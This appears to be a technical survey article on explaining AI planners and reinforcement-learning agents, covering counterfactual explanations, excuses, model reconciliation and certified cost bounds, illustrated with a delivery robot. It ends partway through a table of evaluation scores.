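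Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on 247 crashes in simulated highway driving and on 62 tomato plants that died in a farming simulation. They compared it with five methods that pick out an important moment in the episode, such as one where the agent was unsure what to do. These methods can't suggest a different action, so the researchers tried random actions at that moment.

| | Highway: ACTER | Highway: best other method | Farm: ACTER | Farm: best other method |
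|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with a valid sequence | 89% | 53% | 100% | 92% |
| Share of actions changed | 30% | 20% | 42% | 10% |
| Chance of avoiding failure under other conditions | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ACTER's lead on the highway shows that searching over several actions helps. It is weaker evidence for the evolutionary algorithm, because the other methods could change only one action, at a moment chosen for a different purpose. In the farm task, changing one action was enough to avoid 92% of the failures, while ACTER changed about four of the ten actions on average. Gajcin and Dusparic explain that harvesting earlier often saved the plant. Many of ACTER's other changes may therefore have been unnecessary, and a user would benefit from a check that undoes the changes one at a time.

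The paper describes ACTER as the most robust method in both tasks, but its published figures support this only for the highway task. For the farm task, the table gives a robustness of 0.0 for ACTER and for every other method that found a valid sequence. Taken literally, this would mean that none of the sequences could save a plant in different weather, which is hard to reconcile with the benefit of harvesting earlier. The same table gives ACTER's recency as 35, although the paper defines recency as a number between 0 and 1. That may be a missing decimal point, but the zeros can't be explained so simply.

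A simulator also doesn't avoid the need for a causal model, because it contains one. "The same chance events" has a clear meaning for weather that the farmer can't affect, but a less clear one for the corridors. A simulator might draw one random number per trip to decide whether the robot meets a crowd, whichever corridor it enters. The crowded trip, replayed through the side corridor, then costs 17. If the simulator instead draws a separate number for each corridor, the replayed trip usually costs 7. The two simulators are equally accurate about each corridor alone, so testing their forward probabilities would not show which one to trust for replays.

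### Letting the agent carry on

All these methods look for better actions. A user may instead want to know what this particular agent would do after one different action, which the first section called continuation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* defines the standard quantity for this, the *action value* Q^π(s, a). It is the expected total reward if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy π. The forward answer to "Why *a* rather than *b*?" is then the difference

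Q^π(s, a) − Q^π(s, b).

Under uncertainty, continuation and replanning can disagree even about which action is better. Suppose the robot can make a small detour, at a cost of 1, to a window that shows whether the short corridor is crowded. (Leave the side corridor aside.) A robot that used this information well would take the short corridor when it was clear and the long one otherwise, at an expected cost of

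0.8 × (1 + 6) + 0.2 × (1 + 9) = 7.6.

This is 0.4 less than the proposed plan. But suppose the robot has never learned to use what it sees at the window and takes the short corridor regardless. Its expected cost with the detour is then 1 + 8 = 9. If a user asks why the robot doesn't look first, the answer under continuation is that looking would cost 1 more. That is true of this robot and a good reason not to send it to the window today. Replanning shows that the robot could lower its expected cost by looking first and using what it sees, which matters more to someone who can retrain it.

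Many learning agents store estimates of action values, so a program could simply report those. But a stored value is the agent's own forecast, and it may be wrong, especially for actions the agent has seldom tried. Letting the agent continue in a simulator tests the forecast. However, a single run can mislead. If the user sees one trip by each route, there is a one-in-five chance that the short corridor will cost 16 and look worse than the long one. The cost of the short corridor has a standard deviation of 4, so the average of 64 trips has a standard error of

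4 / √64 = 0.5.

Even with that many trips, the true difference of 1 is only twice the standard error. A program that shows users two runs side by side should therefore also give the averages.

The agent's policy can also show what would have changed its decision. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents a software library with two methods for this. One changes the agent's past actions and the other its future actions. Both search for a state in which the agent would decide differently, ideally one it can reach in few steps, with high certainty and by a path that its own policy makes likely.

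The researchers tested these methods on an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated hire scheme. Both methods found such a state for 99% of the 100 decisions. Searching through past actions took 71 seconds on average, and searching through future actions took 35. A neural network that constructs the altered state directly took less than a thousandth of a second, after many hours of training, but 18% of its states broke basic rules, such as the limit on the number of bicycles a station can hold. The search methods made no such errors because the simulator produced every state they considered.

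As with the false door reading in the first section, these methods explain when the agent would change its decision but not whether the other decision would be better.

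## When no plan satisfies the user's request

A comparison needs a second plan, and sometimes none exists. Suppose the robot's key is missing and building work has closed the long corridor and the stairs, so the robot has no way to collect the parcel. If the planner has proved this, and has not merely run out of time, "There is no plan" is a true answer, but the building manager can do little with it. Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, describe unsolvable problems as perhaps the hardest kind to put right, because there is no plan to inspect for errors. A more useful answer names a change that would make a plan possible:

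| Change | Cheapest plan afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Someone unlocks the door | Short corridor | 3 |
| Someone replaces the key | Key, door, short corridor | 6 |
| The long corridor reopens | Long corridor | 9 |
| The stairs reopen | Stairs | 12 |

If the user's wishes rule out every plan, a program can list the wishes that conflict, as the system in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* does. This list doesn't help when the obstacle is in the agent's environment, such as the building it works in.

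### Excuses

*Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) calls a small change to the starting state that would let the agent find a plan an *excuse*. The idea came from a household robot whose sensors often failed. If the camera missed an object on a table, the planner couldn't use that object, and the robot had to tell its user what was wrong. An excuse can therefore add objects as well as alter facts. It may not alter a fact that could make the goal true, because if the goal were for the robot to have a parcel, the easiest excuse would be a starting state in which it already has one.

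An excuse can meet three standards. It is *acceptable* if no part of it would be enough on its own, which rules out "replace the key and reopen the stairs". It is *good* if no other excuse accounts for it. An unlocked door would let the robot through, but the robot could unlock the door itself if it had the key, so the missing key is the better excuse. A good excuse is *perfect* if no other good excuse has a lower cost, where the designer assigns a cost to each kind of change.

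Two excuses can also explain each other. Göbelbecker and colleagues describe a robot outside two locked rooms, each of which contains the key to the other. If the robot had the key to the second room, it could unlock that room. If the second room were unlocked, the robot could get the first room's key from it and use that to get the second room's key from the first. Neither excuse is more fundamental than the other, so both count as good.

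To find an excuse, their program gives the planner extra actions that each change a fact or add an object. The planner can use them only before the first ordinary action, and they are so expensive that an optimal planner uses as few as possible. Suppose each change costs 100. Replacing the key and making the trip then costs 106, compared with 109 for reopening the long corridor and 112 for the stairs, so the planner chooses the key. It can't choose to have the door unlocked for 103, because the program leaves out changes that one of the robot's own actions could make. (Cycles like the one with the two rooms are an exception.)

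### Asking for a particular kind of plan

An excuse makes the goal reachable, but the user may have asked for more than that. If the key is back in its place and the other two routes are still closed, the robot has a plan of cost 6, but none that leaves the key alone. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) look for the smallest change that would allow a plan to satisfy this kind of request.

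The user's request takes the form of a property that a plan may or may not have. Gigante and colleagues write it in *linear temporal logic over finite sequences*, which combines statements about single states with words such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". For example, "always, the robot does not hold the key" is true of a plan if the robot holds the key in none of the states along the way. The user also decides which kinds of change to allow. There are then two kinds of *counterfactual scenario*:

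- An *existential* scenario is the problem that results from the fewest changes after which at least one plan has the property.
- A *universal* scenario is the problem that results from the fewest changes after which there is at least one plan and every plan has the property.

Reopening the long corridor is enough to give the robot a plan in which it doesn't pick up the key. To rule out every plan in which it does, someone also has to take the key away, because the robot could still fetch it needlessly and then use the long corridor.

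The user probably wants something between the two, a plan without the key that the robot would actually choose. If the long corridor is open, an optimal planner still uses the key, because that plan costs 6 and the corridor plan costs 9. If someone unlocks the door instead, the optimal plan costs 3 and doesn't involve the key. Opening the corridor and unlocking the door are both single changes that give existential scenarios, since the definition ignores plan costs.

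Gigante and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a food delivery example. Meat, coffee and a truck are at a depot, and the driver is at a coffee shop. The meat has to go to a butcher's and the coffee to the coffee shop. There are no footpaths, so the driver can't reach the truck and no plan exists. In their existential scenario, the driver starts at the depot instead, and can load the truck, unload the meat at the butcher's and then take the coffee to the coffee shop.

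Moving the driver to the depot is a sensible answer, but it isn't the smallest change by their own count, which is the number of facts that switch between true and false. It switches two facts, "the driver is at the coffee shop" and "the driver is at the depot". Switching only the second also makes the deliveries possible, but it puts the driver in both places at once. The user can prevent this by adding plausibility constraints, for example that the driver is in exactly one place. Göbelbecker and colleagues avoid the problem by treating a position as one fact with several possible values. Even then, moving the truck to the coffee shop counts as just as small a change as moving the driver to the depot, although the driver could get a lift and nobody can move the truck without a driver.

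Next, suppose the user wants the truck to end up back at the depot after the deliveries. Some plans already do this, so an existential scenario requires no change. To make every plan do it, Gigante and colleagues add "the truck is at the depot" to the goal. A person would call that one change. But their measure for goals counts every combination of true and false facts that starts or stops satisfying the goal, including impossible combinations. The example has at least 14 facts, which give the positions of the goods, the truck and the driver. The original goal fixes two of them, and the new condition rules out every combination in which a third is false, which makes at least

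2¹⁴⁻³ = 2,048

changes. The truck can really finish in only two wrong places, the butcher's and the coffee shop, so a goal that rules out just those two final states needs only 2 changes. By the formal measure that is the better answer, although the general rule is easier to understand.

### "As expensive as planning"

Gigante and colleagues also study how hard it is to decide whether a scenario exists within a given number of changes. The difficulty depends on what may change.

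| What may change | At least one plan | Every plan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Goal | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Preconditions of actions | PSPACE-complete | At most NEXP^NP |

A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems in PSPACE, and planning is one of them. For the last entry, Gigante and colleagues have only an upper limit, a class that allows running times to grow exponentially. They don't know whether the problem is that hard.

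They conclude that finding a scenario is often only as expensive as planning, and that this shows their proposal to be practical. But the result concerns memory in the worst case and says little about time. Their proof for the starting state tries every permitted starting state in turn and reuses the same memory. With 50 facts and up to four changes, there are

50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 = 251,175

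changed starting states, and each gives a planning problem of its own. At one second per problem, the search could take almost three days.

Göbelbecker and colleagues prove a similar result for excuses, provided an excuse adds only a limited number of objects. Unlike Gigante and colleagues, they also report experiments, in which they took solvable problems from planning competitions and damaged them in four rounds by deleting facts and objects. For one logistics problem, an optimal search took 77 seconds on the intact version and 1,760 seconds after the fourth round. A faster search without a guarantee of optimality took about a second on each version, but its excuse after the fourth round had a cost of 5.5, when 4.5 would have been enough. For the two largest storage problems, the faster search solved the intact versions in 2 and 23 minutes but found no excuse for any damaged version within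 the 30-minute limit. So finding an excuse can take much longer than finding a plan, even though the two problems belong to the same complexity class.

### When the user is mistaken

Sometimes the user is only mistaken about the building, and nothing in it has to change. Suppose the key is in its place, the long corridor is closed and the robot proposes its usual plan. The user asks why it doesn't take the long corridor, which they believe is open and costs only 5. They need to know that the corridor is closed, but not how to reopen it, since the robot already has a good plan.

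Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, explain plans by correcting such mistakes. *Model reconciliation* compares the planning model with the user's own model of the problem and looks for the fewest corrections that make the robot's plan optimal in both. Here it is enough to tell the user either that the corridor is closed or that it costs 9. A user who hears only about the cost will still expect the robot to take the corridor if the key goes missing. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* mentions a study in which users valued formally equivalent corrections differently, so a program shouldn't choose among them at random.

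A correct explanation can also stop justifying the plan when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this sees the robot tuck in its arm before carrying a block, and wonders why. The shortest explanation is that the robot can't move until its arm is tucked in. But if the user later learns that the torso has to be low too, they will expect a separate action for that, and the plan will look wrong again. An explanation can avoid this by instead telling the user that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the arm lowers the torso. The plan then stays optimal in the user's model whatever else they learn about the robot.

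In tests on block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten ways, two or three corrections were enough. For one problem, finding the corrections took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours (6,850 seconds) with ten. The method requires the user's model, which the program would normally have to learn. Krarup and colleagues also expect the two models to differ, but their constrained problems require only the user's questions.

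The right explanation depends on what the manager knows. When all three routes are blocked, a manager who believes that the key is on its hook needs to be told that it is missing. The 2017 method doesn't cover this case because it starts from a plan that is optimal for the robot. Caglar and colleagues describe later work that explains unsolvable problems by updating the user's model. A manager who already knows about the key and the closures needs an excuse, which is a single change that would allow the parcel to be collected.

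A third possibility is that the planning model is wrong. If the stairs reopened this morning and nobody updated the model, the manager is right. The search for an excuse returns "if the stairs were open" whether or not they are actually closed, so somebody has to go and look. The model's description of an action can also be wrong. *A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects* (Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, 2023) lets the planner insert effects that may be missing and report them to the user with the plan. If the modeller forgot to state that unlocking the door makes it passable, the user would see this effect in the report and could confirm it.

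### Changes that somebody can make

Pozanco and colleagues surveyed ways to change a planning problem's facts, actions, starting state and goal. They found very few systems that combine even two of these kinds of change, and no systematic way to compare, for example, a new action with a different goal. They also found no work that creates entirely new actions.

Sometimes no single kind of change is enough. Suppose the robot also has to post a letter, which it can't do from the stairs, and the stairs are the only route that anyone can reopen. The robot has a plan only if the stairs are reopened and the letter is dropped from the goal. A program that changes only the starting state will report that nothing can be done, or will suggest a route that nobody can open.

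In *On the revision of planning tasks*, Herzig, Menezes and colleagues (2014) give every possible action an extra precondition, a fact that records whether the action is available. Adding an action then means changing one fact in the starting state, so a program can weigh it against other changes to that state. They handle changes to the goal in the same logical framework but as a separate operation.

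A program that could make every kind of change would still need a way to identify the realistic ones. Caglar and colleagues point out that the usual searches treat all changes that make a problem solvable as equally likely. In one of their test problems, chairs, tables and walls block a cleaning robot, and removing a wall counts as one change, just like removing a chair. They tested whether language models could pick out the reasonable changes. GPT-4, the stronger of the two models they tried in 2023, suggested changes that made 399 of 564 unsolvable problems solvable, but only 136 of these suggestions met the researchers' definition of reasonable. Checking only that a plan now exists would have accepted all 399. Newer models may well suggest reasonable changes more often.

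People who know the building can supply the missing information by rating how much trouble each change would be. Suppose the manager has a master key and rates unlocking the door at 1, replacing the robot's key at 20 and reopening either of the other routes at 500. Unlocking the door is then the obvious suggestion. Göbelbecker and colleagues' program would still suggest a new key, because it leaves out any change that the robot could make itself with that key. Their preference for deeper causes suits someone who wants to know what went wrong, but a manager who wants the parcel today should also see unlocking the door on the list.

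## Checking the claim against the planner

So far, the robot's planner has always found the cheapest plan that satisfied the foil. Many planners don't. Suppose the robot has a weak planner that stops at the first plan it finds. When the manager asks for a plan without the key, this planner returns the stairs at 12, and the explanation program reports that doing without the key costs

12 − 6 = 6 more.

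The true figure is 3, because the long corridor costs 9. Yet the stairs do lead to the parcel at a cost of 12, and the robot can use them without the key. A manager who would accept an extra cost of up to 4 per trip will refuse to lend the key, although lending it would add only 3.

### Four things a claim can be true of

A claim is *faithful* to something if it is true of that thing. Claims about an alternative plan can concern the planning model, the set of all plans, the planner's decision process or the world, and each kind of claim needs its own check.

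| Claim | What it is about | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The stairs lead to the parcel without the key, at a cost of 12 | The planning model | Step through the plan |
| No plan without the key costs less than 9 | The set of plans | Prove a lower bound |
| The planner rejected the long corridor because it costs more | The planner's decision process | Change the cost and run the planner again, or inspect its search |
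| A trip through the long corridor costs the robot 9 | The world | Send the robot that way |

A claim can pass one check and fail the next. The plan that uses the stairs is valid, but it isn't the best plan without the key. Suppose the program then uses a better planner for the comparison, which finds the long corridor and proves that no plan without the key costs less. "3 more" is now true of the set of plans, but it would still be false that the robot's own planner rejected the long corridor because of its cost, since that planner never considered it. Even if a planner did compare the two routes and choose the one with the lower cost, its costs may be out of date, for example because a new carpet has slowed the robot so much that the long corridor now costs 14. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* assumes that the planning model is correct, so its checks can't detect the carpet.

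The figure of 6 is correct only as the amount that lending the key adds to the trip's cost if the robot plans again with the same weak planner. Without the key, the robot will probably take the stairs, and the trip will cost 12. With a better planner, the loan would add only 3. A manager who knows both figures can lend the key and require the robot to use the long corridor.

### Giving a range instead of a figure

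The program can avoid the false claim by reporting only what it knows about the cost of the best alternative. Let U₀ be the cost of the proposed plan and c₁ the cost of the best plan that satisfies the foil. Any plan that satisfies the foil gives an upper bound U₁, because the best one can't cost more. A lower bound L₁ requires an argument that covers every such plan. If

L₁ ≤ c₁ ≤ U₁,

then subtracting U₀ gives

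L₁ − U₀ ≤ c₁ − U₀ ≤ U₁ − U₀.

The weak planner's route by the stairs gives U₁ = 12. If another program can show that every plan without the key costs at least 8, the difference lies between 8 − 6 = 2 and 12 − 6 = 6. "Between 2 and 6 more" is true, and the range shows the manager that the stairs may not be the best route.

How narrow the range must be depends on the decision. A manager who would accept 6 more can lend the key now, and one who would accept only 1 more can refuse. The manager with a limit of 4 needs a narrower range, so the program should keep working. Once it finds the long corridor, the range shrinks to between 2 and 3, and this manager can lend the key even though the exact figure is still unknown.

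Some bounds require no extra planning. If the planner has proved that the proposed plan is optimal, every alternative costs at least 6. Plans from later questions can also improve earlier answers. Suppose the manager then also forbids the stairs, and the weak planner returns the long corridor. This plan doesn't use the key either, so the program should correct its earlier answer from "6 more" to "at most 3 more". The user may also supply a bound. If the manager asks about the long corridor by name, the program only has to check that route and add up its cost.

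### How often a planner finds no answer

Krarup and colleagues tested how a real planner copes with added constraints. They took twelve problems from planning competitions, four each about the schedule of a space station crew, the stacking of crates with trucks and hoists, and the control of lifts. For each problem, they generated ten random questions of each of their seven types, which made

12 × 7 × 10 = 840

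constrained problems. A planner called POPF had three minutes for each one, or six minutes if it came from the slowest crate problem. It found no plan for 86 of them.

| Constraint | Unsolved, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Remove an action | 30 |
| Allow an action only within a period | 18 |
| Require an action within a period | 13 |
| Move an action earlier or later | 11 |
| Reverse the order of two actions | 9 |
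| Add an action | 5 |
| Replace an action at a given point | 0 |

Nobody proved that any of the 86 was unsolvable, partly because the researchers discarded constrained problems that were provably unsolvable and generated new ones. Whether the 86 were solvable therefore remained unknown.

The unanswered questions probably include two different kinds of case. All ten removals failed in each of two small crew problems, which accounts for 20 of the 30 unsolved removals. The plan for one of these problems has only 12 actions, and POPF had solved the original problem almost instantly. If three minutes aren't enough once an action is forbidden, the goal may well require that action. Krarup and colleagues also suggest this, and it would make sense for astronauts, who have to eat and sleep. The slowest crate problem took 245 seconds even without a constraint, and 29 of its 70 questions went unanswered.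 Here POPF may have run out of time. The user would see the same result in both cases, so the program shouldn't report "no plan found" as "impossible".

Krarup and colleagues report that removing an action had the smallest average effect on plan quality and typically changed planning time by only 0.02 seconds. But these figures exclude the quarter of removal questions that went unsolved, because those had no plan to measure. A user who asks why an action is in the plan will usually get a quick answer, but will sometimes get none.

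### When the alternative is better than the proposed plan

Some constraints led to better plans. The largest improvement came from replacing an action in the slowest crate problem, which shortened the plan from 256.171 to 171.341, so the original plan can't have been optimal.

Krarup and colleagues welcome such results because they show that a user's question can lead to a better plan. But the results also give reason to doubt the other comparisons for the same problem. If a different foil led to a plan of length 200, that plan would seem to save about 56 compared with the proposed plan. Yet it would be about 29 longer than the plan of 171.341, which the planner could have proposed in the first place.

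The program therefore has to distinguish the difference from the proposed plan from the price of the foil, which is the difference between the best plan with the foil and the best plan without it. The price can never be negative. Let L₀ be a lower bound for the original problem, and let U be the cost of the cheapest plan found for it so far, including plans found while answering questions. The price then lies between

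max(0, L₁ − U) and U₁ − L₀.

If the proposed plan is optimal, both L₀ and U equal its cost, and the two differences are the same.

The experiment's other figures are hard to interpret without lower bounds. The median increase in plan length was 3.681 for the easier problems and 2.002 for the harder ones. The increase may be smaller for the harder problems only because their proposed plans were further from optimal to begin with. One foil added 2,541 to a crew schedule of 2,880, which could be because the foil requires a much longer schedule or because the planner's second plan was poor.

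### Validating a plan

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) describes three guarantees of an optimal planner: its plans are correct, no other plan has a lower cost, and any problem it reports as unsolvable really is. A *validator*, such as the VAL program that checks alternative plans against the original problem, tests the first guarantee and calculates the plan's cost.

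Validation is routine because the plan contains everything the validator needs. The validator is much simpler than the planner, and researchers have proved some validators correct, for plans with and without durations. In the robot's case, a validator confirms that the proposed plan costs 6 and the stairs cost 12, but it doesn't search for the long corridor.

The program should take both costs from the validator, because the constrained problem may contain bookkeeping actions. For example, Krarup and colleagues' stricter form of inclusion adds a final 0.1-minute action to check that the suggested action contributed to a goal. Their program removes this action from the plan, so its duration shouldn't count toward the plan's cost.

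### Proving a lower bound

Checking the second promise requires a *certificate*, a record that lets a separate program confirm the planner's claim without relying on the planner. Dold and colleagues propose certificates that prove no plan costs less than a given amount. Each uses an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that no action can make false.

Suppose the program wants to prove that no plan without the key costs less than 9. A suitable invariant is "the robot does not have the key, the door is locked, and either the robot has not collected the parcel or it has spent at least 9". The proof has three parts:

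1. The invariant holds at the start, when the robot has no key and no parcel and the door is locked.
2. Every permitted action preserves it. The long corridor and the stairs lead to the parcel but cost 9 and 12. The robot may not fetch the key, so it can't unlock the door or use the short corridor.
3. If the robot has collected the parcel and the invariant holds, it has spent at least 9.

So every plan without the key costs at least 9. Since the long corridor costs exactly 9, the difference from the proposed plan is exactly 3. The proof requires checking each action once, not listing every possible plan.

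Larger problems need longer invariants, which a planner can write during its search. Dold and colleagues show how to do this for A\*, a widely used search method. A\* always extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an estimate of the remaining cost, which must never be too high. The invariant lists the states that the search has explored, with the cost of reaching them, and uses the estimates to rule out the rest. Recording the proof multiplies the running time by at most a constant factor, as long as proving the estimates does too. The proof checker relies only on simple rules of arithmetic and logic, so an error in the planner can't make it accept a false bound.

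If A\* has to stop early, the lowest sum on its list is still a lower bound on the cost of every plan it has yet to complete. For example, if the program stops the search at the start, when the estimate for a trip without the key is 8, then L₁ = 8. The weak planner doesn't keep these estimates, but the program can use another planner to get the bound, because the bound applies to the problem regardless of which planner produced the plan.

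However, a certificate can't reveal an error in the constraint itself. If the constraint that forbids the key accidentally blocks the long corridor too, the program could prove that every remaining plan costs at least 12 and report "exactly 6 more" with a certificate attached. One safeguard is to check that the constrained problem still allows some plans known to satisfy the foil.

### Proving that no plan exists

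An invariant that doesn't mention cost can prove that a problem is unsolvable. If the robot has no key, and both the long corridor and the stairs are closed, then "the robot does not have the key, the door is locked and the robot has not collected the parcel" is true at the start. No action can make it false, so the robot can never collect the parcel.

Certificates of this kind have existed since 2017 for problems without durations. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) extends them to *temporal planning*, in which actions take time and can overlap, as in the warehouse. Wang and Abdulaziz's program translates the planning problem into a set of simple machines with clocks. A separate program explores what the machines can do and produces a certificate if they can't reach the goal, and a third program checks the certificate.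 Wang and Abdulaziz proved the translation correct with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The certificate checker has a similar proof.

They tested the method on 397 unsolvable problems, with a limit of 30 minutes and 48 gigabytes of memory for each.

| Type of problem | Certified as unsolvable |
|---|---|
| Mending fuses by the light of matches | 3 of 9 |
| Starting and ending parallel jobs within set periods | 3 of 8 |
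| Treating items in a fixed order | 1 of 12 |
| Moving pallets with more battery power | 0 of 128 |
| Moving pallets with less battery power | 68 of 240 |

The total solved was 75, or 19%. The most successful of the other programs tested solved 146, but it has no such proof of correctness. So even when no plan exists, an explanation program will often be unable to prove that, especially while a user waits for an answer.

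Users of a certificate must also trust some things that it doesn't prove. The method first turns general descriptions such as "a robot loads a pallet" into one action for each robot, pallet and shelf, using software that Wang and Abdulaziz have not yet verified. If that software left out the action of taking the long corridor, the certificate would prove that a different problem was unsolvable. Language models wrote over 99% of the part of the proof that deals with numbers such as battery levels, but this matters little because Isabelle checked it like any other proof. People still have to make sure that the definitions describe the planning problems they care about.

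Krarup and colleagues find certificates of unsolvability unsatisfying as explanations. The robot's invariant comes close to being an explanation, since it refers to the missing key and the locked door, but certificates for larger problems can be enormous. A program can use the certificate to check the claim, then explain it to the user with an excuse, such as "if the key were in its place, there would be a plan".

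### Running the planner again

If a proof takes too long, the program can still look for better alternatives. Many planners make some choices at random, based on a starting number called a *seed*, so running them with other seeds can produce other plans. The program should keep the lowest-cost valid plan. This may lower U₁ but never raises L₁.

Suppose each run of a planner has a 30% chance of finding the long corridor, independently of the others. The chance that ten runs all miss it is

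0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03.

If the planner always discards long corridors early in its search, every run will miss plans that use them, so ten identical answers are no stronger evidence than one. Using a planner that searches differently is therefore a better check than rerunning the same planner with another seed.

Repeated runs can also show whether the foil caused the difference. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* warns that the alternative plan may differ from the proposed one in ways unrelated to the question. One reason, according to Krarup and colleagues, is that even a small addition to the problem can change the order in which the planner tries actions. A program can test for this by adding a constraint that the proposed plan already satisfies. For instance, the robot's proposed plan doesn't use the stairs, so forbidding them shouldn't matter. If the planner now returns the long corridor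 at 9, the planner can produce a difference of 3 even when nothing in the problem requires it, so the program shouldn't attribute a similar difference to the foil.

The table gives wordings that suit each result for the robot, whose proposed plan costs 6.

| What the program has established | What it can tell the user |
|---|---|
| The stairs are a valid route | "There is a route without the key that costs 6 more. There may be a cheaper one." |
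| The stairs are valid, and every route without the key costs at least 8 | "Doing without the key costs between 2 and 6 more." |
| The long corridor is valid, and every route without the key costs at least 9 | "Doing without the key costs exactly 3 more." |
| The planner found no route in three minutes | "The planner found no route without the key in three minutes. There may still be one." |
| The planner found no route, but any route would cost at least 8 | "If there is a route without the key, it costs at least 2 more." |
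| A checker accepted a certificate of unsolvability | "According to the model, there is no route without the key." |

### The planner's own reasons

None of these results explains why the planner proposed its plan, and there may be no reason that would interest the user. Gigante and colleagues point out that a planner may choose arbitrarily among valid plans and so pass over one with the property the user wanted. If a second corridor behind the locked door also costs 3, both routes cost 6, and the planner may take the first one only because it comes first in a list. It would then be false to say that the robot chose this corridor because it costs less, even though it is true that the other corridor would be no better.

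Sometimes a plan leaves out an alternative because of a weakness in the planner's search. Krarup and colleagues suggest that POPF had trouble with the slowest crate problem because its estimates led it towards a complicated solution, and that some constraints prevented this. If so, the accurate answer to "Why didn't the plan do this instead?" would be that the planner's estimates misdirected its search.

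A program can test a stated reason by changing it. Suppose the explanation is that the robot's planner avoids the long corridor because of its cost. The program lowers that cost from 9 to 5 and runs the planner again. An optimal planner has to switch to the long corridor, because 5 is less than the cost of 6 for the plan that fetches the key. A planner that overlooked the corridor will still fetch the key, so the corridor's cost can't have been the reason. If the planner does switch, its choice depends on the cost, but this doesn't reveal how it reached that choice. To find out, someone has to examine a record of the search, which a language model can help put into words.

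One could object that users usually want to know about the problem, not the search. The manager has to decide whether to lend the key, and the order in which the planner considered the routes doesn't matter for that decision. The objection holds when the user is choosing between plans for one problem and the bounds are tight enough to settle the choice. It also holds for an optimal planner's choice between plans of different cost, because such a planner would have chosen the other plan if its cost had been lower.

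Taking the figure from a better planner is wrong when the user has to rely on the original planner again. A planner that missed the long corridor may miss a similar route later, and an explanation that gives the correct figure of 3 would hide this. Someone who has to repair the planner, or predict what it will do unsupervised, needs to know how it searches. When Krarup and colleagues tested their program, one participant wanted an explanation to show "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided".

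### A checking procedure

An explanation program can make these checks in the following order, starting with the cheapest:

1. Confirm that the alternative plan satisfies the foil.
2. Validate both plans against the original problem and take their costs from the validator.
3. If the alternative costs less than the proposed plan, tell the user that the proposed plan wasn't optimal, and use the cheaper plan as the new basis for comparison.
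4. Look for a cheaper alternative among the plans from earlier questions and any the user has suggested, then try other seeds and other planners.
5. Find a lower bound, and check that the constrained problem still allows plans that are known to satisfy the foil. If the decision is important, produce a certificate and have a separate program check it.
6. Report the difference as a range. Stop when the range is narrow enough for the user's decision.
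7. If there is still no alternative, report how long the planner searched. Call the request impossible only if there is a proof.
8. Before giving a reason for the planner's choice, change the supposed reason and run the planner again. If there is no time for this, describe the plans and leave the planner's reasons out.
9. Compare the costs that matter most with records of real trips. If the long corridor has a new carpet, measure it again before deciding whether to lend the key.

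## Explanations worded by language models, and plans made by them

The record of a planner's search is usually too large for people to read, but a language model can pick out the relevant part and put it into words. A language model can also make the plan itself, but then there is no separate planning model or search record to consult, so people need another way to check whether its explanation is true.

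### What a tree search records

Much of the work on putting searches into words concerns *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), a method for choosing actions when outcomes are uncertain. It builds a tree of possible courses of events by repeating four steps, which *SEER* (2025) lists:

1. *Selection*: start from the current state and follow promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. *Expansion*: add a new action there, with the state it leads to.
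3. *Evaluation*: estimate how good that state is, for example by simulating random actions until the task ends.
4. *Backpropagation*: use the result to update the figures for every branch on the path.

These figures are a *visit count*, the number of simulations that went through the branch, and a *value estimate*, the average of their results. Suppose the delivery robot simulates 100 trips before it sets off, and the short corridor is again crowded on one trip in five:

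| Route | Visits | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 80 | 8 |
| Long corridor | 15 | 9 |
| Stairs | 5 | 12 |

The search returns most often to the branches that have done best so far. This saves time, but it leaves the least information about the rejected routes, which users tend to ask about.

Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, show that tree search does not always choose the action with the best average. In one position in the board game Gomoku, their program chose a move with an estimated 55% chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates. The choice was due to another statistic, which averages all simulated games in which the move occurred, whether at once or later. In a variant of noughts and crosses, the program chose a move with slightly more visits over one with a slightly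 better average. An explanation of tree search therefore has to take into account the rule that selects a move from these statistics. Kowalski and colleagues handle this with fixed rules and sentence templates, but they admit that the resulting explanations sound repetitive and too technical.

### Turning a question into evidence

In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) use language models for the first and last steps and ordinary programs for those in between. Their planner assigns vehicles to passengers who book trips. When a user asks a question, a language model first decides whether it concerns a particular decision or the method in general. For general questions, the system looks up passages in a text of about 3,000 words on the transport service and MCTS. Questions about a decision fall into 26 types, each with example translations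 that help a language model turn the question into a logical statement.

A program then evaluates the statement on the search tree. Some questions need a number from one point in the tree or an average over many points. Comparing two branches can require *computation tree logic*, a formal language for statements about branching futures, such as "on every branch, the passenger eventually arrives". The language model writes the answer from the question and the computed result.

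An and colleagues wrote 620 questions with reference answers and asked the system each question three times. They scored the answers with FactCC, which checks the factual consistency of summaries, and BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. The table gives the scores for one attempt per question.

| Explainer | FactCC | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
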